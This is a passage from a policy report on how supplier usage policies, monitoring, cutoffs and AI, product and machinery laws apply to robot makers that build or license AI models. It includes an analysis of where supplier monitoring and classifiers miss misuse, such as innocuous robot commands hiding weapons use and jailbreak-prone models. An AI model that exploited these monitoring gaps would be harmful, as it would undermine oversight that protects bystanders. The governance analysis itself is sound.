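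METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see. A robot maker would have similar reasons to hide details of its model, but it could let an outside group review its fault records and publish what it finds. Figure's dispute with Gruendel instead became public through a lawsuit.

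## Usage policies and monitoring by the model supplier

A supplier can still influence a robot after testing the model. Its contract includes a usage policy that forbids some uses and requires precautions for risky ones. The supplier can also train the model to refuse some requests, monitor the requests that customers send, and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. How many of these controls a robot maker avoids by building its own model depends on how it obtained its previous one.

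### Which controls depend on hosting the model

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes safeguards that block some outputs in real time, and allows the company to warn customers, slow their access or end it. A supplier that hosts the model can use all of these controls.

| Arrangement | Contract terms | Trained refusals | Monitoring by the supplier | Cut-off by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Apply | Intact if the model is unchanged | Possible for every request | Immediate |
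| Licensed weights on the robot | Apply | May weaken when the robot maker adapts the model | Only if the robot maker reports back | Usually limited to new versions and support |
| Open weights | Depend on the licence | May weaken, and users can train them away | None | None |
| Training from scratch | None | Only what the robot maker trains in | None | None |

The supplier loses most of its control once the weights are on the robot, even when the robot maker licenses the model instead of building its own.

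When OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in February 2026, it said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would provide its models only through the cloud, where it can run classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests) and check for itself that the department respects the agreed limits. It would not put its models on "edge devices" (computers in the equipment itself, such as a robot's onboard computer) because someone might use them there for autonomous lethal weapons.

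A supplier could keep some control over licensed weights by requiring the robot to renew its licence online every month. Software companies often do this, but a robot that stopped whenever it failed to reach a licence server would disrupt work in a factory and might be dangerous if it stopped on a staircase.

### What the frontier labs' terms say about robots

Anthropic introduced detailed rules for physical equipment only recently. Its *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, announced controls that took effect on 12 November. They cover hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, such as a mobile robot where people may be present.

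A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Any safety limits on speed, force or reach must be enforced by the equipment or by a controller independent of Claude. This last rule is ordinary functional safety and would protect a bystander even if Claude's plan were wrong.

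The rules are harder to apply to a home robot. Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits, but only if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. A humanoid that could fall on a child would not qualify. If it used Claude as its planner, a qualified person would have to be able to observe it whenever it was working, so on a strict reading, nobody could leave it to clean an empty house. The policy doesn't specify whether a trained owner would count as qualified, or whether one remote operator could watch 20 homes.

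OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention robots. The closest rule forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. Its examples of these areas include medicine and "product safety components". A customer whose robot chose which pills to give someone without human review would probably break this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers a robot carrying hot oil past a toddler, because most of the examples concern administrative decisions, such as those about credit or housing.

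Google addresses robots directly but asks less of its customers than Anthropic, which requires specific safeguards. In the "Hardware Safety" section of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google warns that its robotics models may behave unpredictably and that it has not tested them with every make of robot. Customers operate their hardware "completely at [their] own risk" and agree not to use the models where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

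Google's terms also bar developers from using the service in a product that people under 18 are likely to access, which would seem to exclude a robot in a family home. These terms cover Google's publicly available service, and partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics have presumably negotiated their own.

The three companies' other restrictions also affect robot makers:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
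|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms, and software for targeting or firing | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons | Leaves general prohibitions to a separate policy |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, including by facial recognition | Bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and face databases without consent | Leaves general prohibitions to a separate policy |
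| Training other models | Bans training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission | Bans using its models or outputs to help train substitutes for them | Bans using the service to develop competing models |
| Exceptions | May adjust the limits for some government customers | May approve particular partners and uses | May review applications that use looser safety settings |

A security robot that identified passers-by by their faces would break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Outsiders can't assume that the published policy binds every customer, because there are exceptions.

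The training restrictions could apply to a robot maker that plans to rent a model first and build its own later. A robot maker would need Anthropic's permission to have Claude label its robot recordings, as Figure had a vision-language model do for the first Helix. OpenAI's ban extends to labels and scores, even when another firm trains the resulting model. OpenAI argues that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, though the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors. It is unclear whether a model that only moves a robot's arms counts as a substitute for GPT-6 Astra, but the argument that it does is stronger now that Astra can control arms itself.

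OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", although it allows model evaluation and benchmarking. A robot maker that wanted to test whether Astra would carry out dangerous household requests would be wise to ask OpenAI first. It would be unfortunate if the rule discouraged such tests, since few frontier labs seem to run them.

### Open-weight licences

Licences for open-weight models range from long lists of forbidden uses to almost no conditions. Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models has prohibited using them to operate heavy machinery or transportation technologies where this risks death or injury. Google released PaliGemma, the vision-language model beneath Physical Intelligence's π0, under terms that forbid certain uses and require anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the restrictions. Google also reserved the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or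 otherwise", but it has no obvious way to do so when a copy runs offline.

NVIDIA, which develops the GR00T robot models, has a general licence for open models that, as worded in 2025, ended users' rights if they disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. Physical Intelligence published its code for π0 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence with no rules on weapons, surveillance or safety-critical control. DeepSeek released R1, the model UBTech adapted for its factory humanoids, under the similarly permissive MIT licence, so it placed no limits on how UBTech's robots could use the model.

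A developer can enforce even a strict licence only if someone notices a breach. The developer might learn of one from an accident report or a boastful video, and could then sue.

### How OpenAI dealt with a voice-controlled rifle

The best-known case of a frontier lab stopping a physical use of its model dates from January 2025, when OpenAI cut off an engineer known online as STS 3D. He had connected a motorised rifle to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for spoken conversation with a model. *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (Tangermann) describes a video in which he told the system that they were "under attack from the front left and front right". The rifle turned and fired at the nearby walls, apparently with blanks. OpenAI told him to stop and said its policies banned the use of its services for weapons, or "to automate certain systems that can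 affect personal safety".

OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" the violation before Futurism, Tangermann's publication, contacted it, but did not say how. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that OpenAI had viewed the video, although the statement it quotes doesn't mention this. The video had already gone viral, so the simplest explanation is that someone at OpenAI saw it or heard about it. If so, a developer who hadn't posted a video might have gone unnoticed.

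Automated monitoring could also have flagged the phrase "under attack", but someone playing a video game might say the same thing. The model's replies would have revealed even less, since an instruction to turn 30 degrees to the left looks the same whether the motor is moving a rifle or a camera.

OpenAI could withdraw its model, but the engineer still had the rifle and the motors, and Gizmodo pointed out that open-source models could do the same job. The case also weakens OpenAI's later argument that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device. A person gave the rifle its orders, so it was not fully autonomous, but a model in the cloud helped aim it.

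### Weapons cases at Anthropic

Anthropic has published evidence that a supplier can detect weapons work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that users had developed software for firearms, missiles and armed drones, and for the systems that aim and control them. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, and told the authorities where appropriate.

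These users wanted help with software, intelligence gathering or procurement, so their requests could reveal what they were making. Requests from a working robot are often just "go to the door" or "pick up the box", which reveal less. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and outsiders can't tell how many others it missed.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of AI models on tasks such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target. The models could do some military and intelligence work that previously required scarce experts. Anthropic concluded that it needed safeguards on its own platform, including a new classifier. A robot maker that trained an equally capable model would have to build its own classifier.

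No frontier lab appears to have announced cutting off a customer for running an ordinary robot unsafely. Anthropic's rules on physical actions had been in force for only about three weeks by early December. Anthropic would also struggle to enforce some of them, because it can't tell from Claude's requests whether a robot has an independent force limit.

A supplier's refusal matters less if the customer can go elsewhere. Glover (2026) notes in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that the Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI after rejecting stricter terms from Anthropic. OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But its contract bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A large robot maker could also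 look for a supplier with looser terms instead of training its own model.

### Whether a robot maker would monitor better

A robot maker can know much more about its robots than a model supplier does. Suppose several robots in a fleet begin gripping glasses too hard. The robot maker could find the pattern in the fingertip sensor readings and connect it to customers' complaints. The supplier of the planning model might see only a series of requests to clear the table.

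In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that giving a model a body changes its risks, because a factual error or a prompt that defeats its safeguards can lead to a physical accident. They suggest that model developers work with hardware manufacturers to understand how people use the robots and what could go wrong, since a supplier can't learn all of this from the model alone.

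A supplier may not be monitoring for accidents. Google logs paying customers' requests and responses for a limited time, solely to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to make disclosures the law requires. A robot that repeatedly dropped knives could be dangerous without anyone having misused the model. Google also promises not to use the logged material to improve its products, which should reassure a robot maker worried about helping to train a future competitor, but also rules out using the logs to improve the robot's behaviour.

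A robot maker can also fix a fault across its whole fleet if the robots connect to its servers. Tesla carried out its December 2023 Autopilot recall with a software update, but the company acted only after a regulator had investigated.

The robot maker usually has more to lose from stopping sales than its model supplier does. In an invented example, a robot maker sells 10,000 robots a year at $30,000 each and pays its supplier $2,000 per robot. Halting sales for a year would cost the robot maker $300 million in revenue and the supplier $20 million, which might be a tiny part of the supplier's business. The supplier can therefore refuse more easily.

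On the other hand, the robot maker has strong reasons to prevent accidents, which could lead to lawsuits or drive away buyers. Its name is on the machine, and terms like Google's leave it with the risk. Its incentives to prevent harm are weaker when a paying customer wants to use the robot against somebody else, for example to follow people or carry a weapon. An outside supplier's refusal to allow such uses is most valuable in those cases.

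In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies pledged not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots and to review customers' plans where possible. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot carrying a rifle during a military exercise. The robot resembled one of Unitree's, but Unitree said it did not sell to the military. A maker's pledge is hard to enforce once a robot has been resold, and if the maker builds its own foundation model, no outside supplier can enforce the pledge by withdrawing access to one.

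Closer monitoring also reduces the privacy of the people who live with the robot. The recordings that would help a robot maker investigate a dropped knife may show a family's bedroom or a child's face. A model supplier's rules on surveillance would limit what a robot maker could do with the supplier's model and those recordings, but they would not apply if the robot maker had built its own model.

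### How much Figure lost by building its own model

Supplier monitoring of Figure ended when the company replaced OpenAI's models with an open-weight VLM, well before it trained a large model from scratch. When Figure later pretrained Helix 2.5 itself, it lost only the previous VLM's licence terms and any refusals that remained after that model's robot training.

A robot maker that replaces a hosted planning model with its own removes the supplier's oversight of how the model is used. Suppose a company making security robots rents its planner from Anthropic and then wants the robots to identify protesters by their faces. Anthropic could notice the requests and refuse them, though it might miss them. If the company had trained the planner itself, no model supplier would be able to refuse.

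## AI laws and whether they reach a robot maker's model

A security company that trains its own planner no longer has a supplier that could refuse to help identify protesters, but some laws still apply to it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses whoever built the model. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and barred everyone from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. The first ban would cover a robot patrolling for the police, but probably not one patrolling a shopping centre for its owner. Data protection law would still limit what the shopping centre's robot could do. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it has no equivalent of Anthropic's ban on mounting weapons on unmanned platforms.

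Most new AI law regulates models rather than their uses. Lawmakers have used two tests to decide which models to cover: what the model produces and how much computing went into training it, usually measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Both tests fit chatbots better than robots. A planning model that writes text can meet them, but a network that only moves a robot's arms usually doesn't, even if it is very large.

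### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many downstream systems. If a robot maker sells a product in the EU with its own general-purpose model inside, the Act normally treats the model as being on the market too, even if the company doesn't offer the model separately.

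The definition sets no compute threshold, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, set one in guidelines adopted in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose those outputs because they let a model create flexible content for many different tasks. Its first draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick.

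A model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the vision-language model (VLM) in Figure's first Helix, passes 10^23 FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Developers of open-weight models that size often train on more tokens than that. The VLM that a robot maker downloads may therefore already be a general-purpose model, in which case its original developer would have duties for it.

### Models that only move a robot

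A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces neither language nor pictures, so it doesn't meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, however much computing its developer used. The guidelines also exclude some other specialised models, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess or video games.

However, the Commission says its test is not absolute, and a model that fails it can still count if it is unusually general. A regulator might argue this about Helix 2.5, for example, because Figure pretrained it on recordings of many kinds of human activity, then adapted it to three household chores, and intends to adapt it to many more. The Act's preamble also treats a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as signs of generality, and a robot model could easily have both.

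The better argument is probably that Helix is not a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act. The Act's preamble attributes the flexibility of these models to their ability to generate content such as text, audio, images or video, and a robot's movements are not content. The definition also refers to a variety of downstream systems, whereas Helix runs only on Figure's robots. Google's Gemini Robotics comes closer to meeting the definition because Google supplies it to several robot makers. The Commission doesn't appear to have ruled on any robot model.

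Whether the law covers a robot maker's model can depend on design choices that have little to do with danger. If the movement model that 1X built on a video generator can still turn text into video, and its training passed 10^23 FLOP, it meets both parts of the Commission's test. A VLA that did the same chores in the same robot would meet only the compute part. A robot that holds conversations also needs a component that generates language, so its maker might owe duties for that component but not for the one that controls the arms.

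### When a firm that adapts a model becomes its provider

Most robot makers adapt an existing model, which raises the question of who the law treats as the adapted model's provider. PYMNTS quotes the Commission's guidelines as calling this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications". The Commission decided that a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The firm's duties then cover only the modification. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the Act's highest-risk category.

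#### Calculation 1: adapting a VLM on 500 hours of recordings

This estimate uses the published details of the first Helix. Its VLM ran seven to nine times a second, so the calculation uses eight training samples a second. Figure gave no token count, so 300 tokens per sample is an assumption. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

- 500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 samples = 14.4 million samples
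- 14.4 million samples × 300 tokens = 4.3 billion tokens
- 6 × 7 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens = about 2 × 10^20 FLOP

| Legal line | FLOP | How far above the adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| EU: modifier becomes a provider, original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 180 times |
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 550 times |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | About 55,000 times |
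| California and New York: frontier model | 10^26 | About 550,000 times |

Figure may have trained on the recordings several times. Even with ten passes, the total would be about one-eighteenth of the lowest threshold, so no plausible error in the assumptions changes the result. A robot maker that adapts a VLM in this way has no duties under the general-purpose rules.

Larger datasets could change that. At the same sampling rate, adapting the same VLM would cross the lowest threshold at about 92,000 hours of recordings. By October 2026, Figure's Index project was collecting more video than that every day. Figure would not train on all of it at eight samples a second, and much of it is repetitive, but a firm with that much data can no longer assume that its adaptation is too small to matter legally.

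The rule allows more additional training when the original model is large. DeepSeek has reported that the model beneath R1, which UBTech adapted for its robots, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. UBTech would need to use roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in its own training to become a provider in the EU, about 6,000 times as much as the Helix adaptation.

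### What providers in the EU have to do

All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and tell firms that build on the model about its abilities and limits, though developers of open-weight models with free licences are mostly exempt from these two duties. The duties took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

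Some of these requirements would be useful in robotics. A robot maker that licenses a general-purpose model has a legal right to information about the model's limits. If it trains its own, its engineers presumably know the limits already, but a factory or family using the robot may not. A summary of Figure's training data could also show people what kinds of home recordings the company uses.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can argue to the Commission that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add models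 below the threshold.

The European Commission says systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are similar to the risks covered in the labs' own safety frameworks. A provider could follow the code without checking whether its model would let a robot put a soft toy on a hot stove.

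The presumption of systemic risk also applies only to general-purpose models. A movement-only model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, would not face the stricter duties if the Commission considered it too specialised. Under these rules, a robot model's output therefore matters more than its training compute. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI in machines use neither test.

### California's SB 53

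California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting the law into practice, the law has companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims.

The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. If a robot maker adapts a frontier lab's model, the lab's operations don't count toward the robot maker's total, because only operations the developer itself used count under the statute.

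| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and types of output | Basic facts plus a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protect staff who report catastrophic dangers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous channel |
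| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

The law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation. The statute imposes that penalty only on large frontier developers, so a smaller firm that passed the compute threshold and published nothing would break the law but not face the fine.

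SB 53 also defines the harm narrowly. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law also counts serious injuries. The harm must come from a single incident and in one of three ways: expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or unsupervised conduct that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or assault if a person did it. A bad update that made robots drop pans of hot oil in hundreds of kitchens might not qualify, because lawyers could dispute whether it was a single incident and an accident would not count as assault.

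The law's list of critical safety incidents is broader in one respect, because it includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If a robot running a model above 10^26 FLOP escaped its operator's control and broke someone's arm, the developer might have to tell the state within 15 days. The statute doesn't distinguish loss of control from an ordinary malfunction.

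A robot model must also meet the California statute's definition of a foundation model. The developer must have trained it on a broad dataset and designed it for "generality of output", and it must be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A movement model outputs only joint positions, but a robot following them can wash a dish or make a bed. California's definition doesn't mention language or images, so it gives a regulator more room to include such a model than the Commission's guidelines do.

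SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. It would have been little help to Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued before the law took effect and had warned about robots strong enough to fracture a skull. An engineer with the same complaint today would have to rely on general employment law, as Gruendel does.

### New York's RAISE Act and the possibility of a federal override

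New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its main duties fall on large developers, which must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended law does not bind anyone until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

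Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and finds that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A robot maker below the compute threshold would gain little by moving from one state to another.

Congress could still replace the state laws, as the White House has proposed in a national framework that would also create no new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the proposal in July as not enacted. If Congress adopted it, the state duties could end before a large US robot maker's model was big enough to trigger them.

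### Calculation 2: Figure's contract with Nscale

Figure is the robot maker most likely to cross 10^26 FLOP soon, although Tesla and Amazon also have the money. In September 2026, Figure signed a contract with the data-centre company Nscale for up to 100,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin graphics processors. Figure says it has initially committed $3.5 billion and intends to raise this to more than $6 billion, and that Nscale is also investing in Figure. The first processors should start running in Texas in the second half of 2027.

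The calculation assumes that each processor performs 10^15 useful FLOP per second. This is well below the chip's advertised peak because processors are sometimes idle until data arrives or other processors finish their work. At this rate, a full deployment would perform 10^20 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

| Legal line | With 10,000 processors | With 100,000 processors |
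|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 116 days | 12 days |

Figure could afford a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 28 million processor-hours. At a hypothetical price of $4 an hour, it would cost $111 million, around 3 percent of Figure's initial $3.5 billion commitment. But eWeek's *Figure AI Commits $3.5B to Nscale Compute for Its Humanoid Robot Push* points out that Figure has raised only about $2 billion and has not paid the $3.5 billion upfront, so it may never use all the processors. It will also spend much of the computing on small experiments and simulation rather than on training one large model.

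The more useful question is whether Figure would want such a large model. Under the first calculation's sampling assumptions, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 276 million hours of video to reach 10^26 FLOP in one pass, which would take Figure more than six years to collect at October's rate. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 28 million hours, or roughly eight months of collection. Amazon already runs a 62-billion-parameter model on robots, so 70 billion is a reasonable guess.

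东方财富网 reports that Figure had just trained a model with more pretraining data and processors than ever before, was working on a larger version, and planned still bigger runs within six months. Figure does not appear to have published the total FLOP for any of them.

If Figure crossed the threshold in 2027 or 2028, it would probably not count as a large developer. At a hypothetical price of $30,000 per robot, it would need to sell about 16,700 robots in a year to bring in $500 million, and it only recently built its 1,000th Figure 03. As a smaller developer, Figure would have to publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. Tesla would count as a large developer immediately. Boston Dynamics would too, because Hyundai owns it and the law counts affiliates' revenue.

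California might therefore classify a Figure model as a frontier model because of its size, while the Commission might exclude the same model from the general-purpose rules because it only moves a robot.

### Frontier labs also fall below the line

The argument that building in-house takes models outside the law assumes that the law covers frontier labs' models, but compute thresholds may not reliably cover them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

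*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining. SB 53 counts all of this training. Commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If he's right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a framework. But the law would not require it to report on a Claude model that stayed below 10^26, even if a robot maker used that model as its planner.

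Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so readers would notice little change. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is also lower, so it covers more models. A model trained with half of 10^26 FLOP is at five times that threshold.

Kaplan also said that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This makes the thresholds hard to enforce, because a regulator could not tell from such estimates whether a model had crossed one. It would have to get the figure from the developer. A robot maker's total would be even harder to estimate, since outsiders know less about how it samples video.

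Compute thresholds also miss other causes of risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's models fell below the 10^26 threshold, although American government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This weakness could carry over to UBTech's factory humanoids without the model approaching a legal threshold.

Goemans and colleagues explain more generally that rules based on training assume training determines what a model can do, but a model can also improve by thinking for longer, using tools or gaining access to specialised data. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. A fleet of robots produces that kind of data. The notes that nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo also worked without further training.

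These objections weaken the case that building models in-house is a special problem. If the thresholds miss many of the models that frontier labs sell, a robot maker that stops renting one may lose no legal protection. Robot makers are also less likely to come under these laws on their own, because the same efficiency gains will let them train better models with less computing power.

According to the statute as published by Counsel Stack, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to make any change. The office of the Governor of California announced further steps towards mandatory standards and oversight in November 2026.

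### China's rules for generative AI services

Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids, so China's rules may affect more robots than any of these laws. Its main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has been in force since August 2023 and has no compute threshold. It covers services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, and exempts firms that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

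The Measures probably cover a home robot that chats with its owner, since it generates speech for a member of the public, but probably not a UBTech humanoid that moves boxes in a car factory. "Other content" could in theory include movements, but the duties would make little sense for them. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, keep forbidden political and other material out of the output, protect users' personal information and handle complaints. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must file its algorithm with the authorities. An official could therefore review a robot's political speech in detail without checking whether its movements are safe, such as how hard it can grip a child's hand.

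In China, a robot maker that offers the public its own model usually faces more regulatory scrutiny than one that calls another company's model, which is the opposite of the worry about in-house models. A firm offering its own model has to complete a full filing, which involves extensive testing of the model's answers. A firm that calls a model someone else has already filed can usually complete a simpler local registration.

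This gives Chinese robot makers a small reason to use a registered model from Alibaba or DeepSeek for conversation, even if they train their own models for movement. Registration does not establish whether the resulting robot is physically safe. The Measures do not cover robots exported from China unless they also provide a service to the public in China.

### The White House Accord

The newest commitments in the United States cover the companies that signed them, regardless of compute or output. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with President Trump to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

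The companies later accepted dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for adding technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those controls into force and, if possible, have independent directors meet to check that the company is complying |

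Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by hiring people and publishing a plan, before anyone had tested a model.

The accord could bring an auditor into Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, which already have a direct interest in robots. But the published commitments don't specify whether "model safety" includes models that control robots, and an auditor interested mainly in cyberattacks might leave them out. Even an audit that covered Nvidia's open-weight GR00T models would not cover the changes robot makers make to the weights after downloading them.

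No company whose main business is robots has signed, including Figure, 1X and Boston Dynamics. Tesla and Amazon, which run their own models on robots, have not signed either. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. If a Tesla humanoid speaks through Grok, the company responsible for its speech has promised to hire an auditor, but Tesla, which is responsible for its movements, has not. Elon Musk runs both companies.

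### What a robot maker changes by building its own planner

The effect of these rules depends on the layer and on where the firm sells. The table applies them to four cases. It leaves out China, where most of the closed American models are not offered to the public.

| Robot maker's choice | EU general-purpose rules | California and New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents GPT-6 Astra as a planner | OpenAI has the duties, almost certainly including those for systemic risk | OpenAI has the duties if Astra used more than 10^26 FLOP | OpenAI has signed |
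| Adapts an open-weight VLM on 500 hours of data | Original developer keeps any duties; robot maker adds none | None for the robot maker | Applies only if the original developer signed |
| Trains its own text-writing planner with 10^24 FLOP | Robot maker must document the model and summarise its data, but need not assess systemic risk | None | None |
| Trains its own movement model with 10^26 FLOP or more | Probably none | Possible, depending on the meaning of "foundation model" | None |

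A robot maker that replaces Astra with a modest planner of its own avoids the strictest European duties. Those duties are mainly tests for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, which a planner trained with 10^24 FLOP is much less likely than Astra to pose. Losing the tests would matter more if the smaller planner turned out to be nearly as capable as Astra, which Kaplan's figures make easier to imagine.

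Whether a robot maker licenses or builds the model that controls movement makes almost no difference to how strictly the law regulates it. The general-purpose rules probably exclude Google's vision-language-action (VLA) model as well as Figure's, so a robot maker that licensed its arm-control software would not bring that software under stricter law. Discouraging robot makers from training their own models would therefore not close this gap.

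## Machinery and product safety law

A movement model that falls outside the AI laws still becomes part of a machine, and governments regulated machines long before neural networks controlled them. Product law makes the manufacturer responsible for the whole robot, whether it trained, licensed or downloaded the model. This is the main argument against the claim that the law leaves a gap when robot makers build their own models. The argument is good for physical hazards such as crushed fingers and falling robots, but weaker for cases where a robot moves perfectly and does the wrong thing.

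### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Machines sold in the EU have to meet the 2006 Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation will replace it, according to an EU notice. Under both laws, the manufacturer assesses the machine's risks, designs it to meet a list of essential safety requirements, keeps a technical file and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, no one outside the company has to check this work.

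The Regulation has no legal category for robots. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the Regulation refers instead to "autonomous" machinery and to "self-evolving behaviour", which covers at least some machine learning. A self-evolving machine must stay within the tasks and space its manufacturer defined, and people must be able to correct it. An autonomous mobile machine must keep to a set zone or detect obstacles, and a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely. The manufacturer must also consider psychological stress, since a tall robot may frighten a child or a patient.

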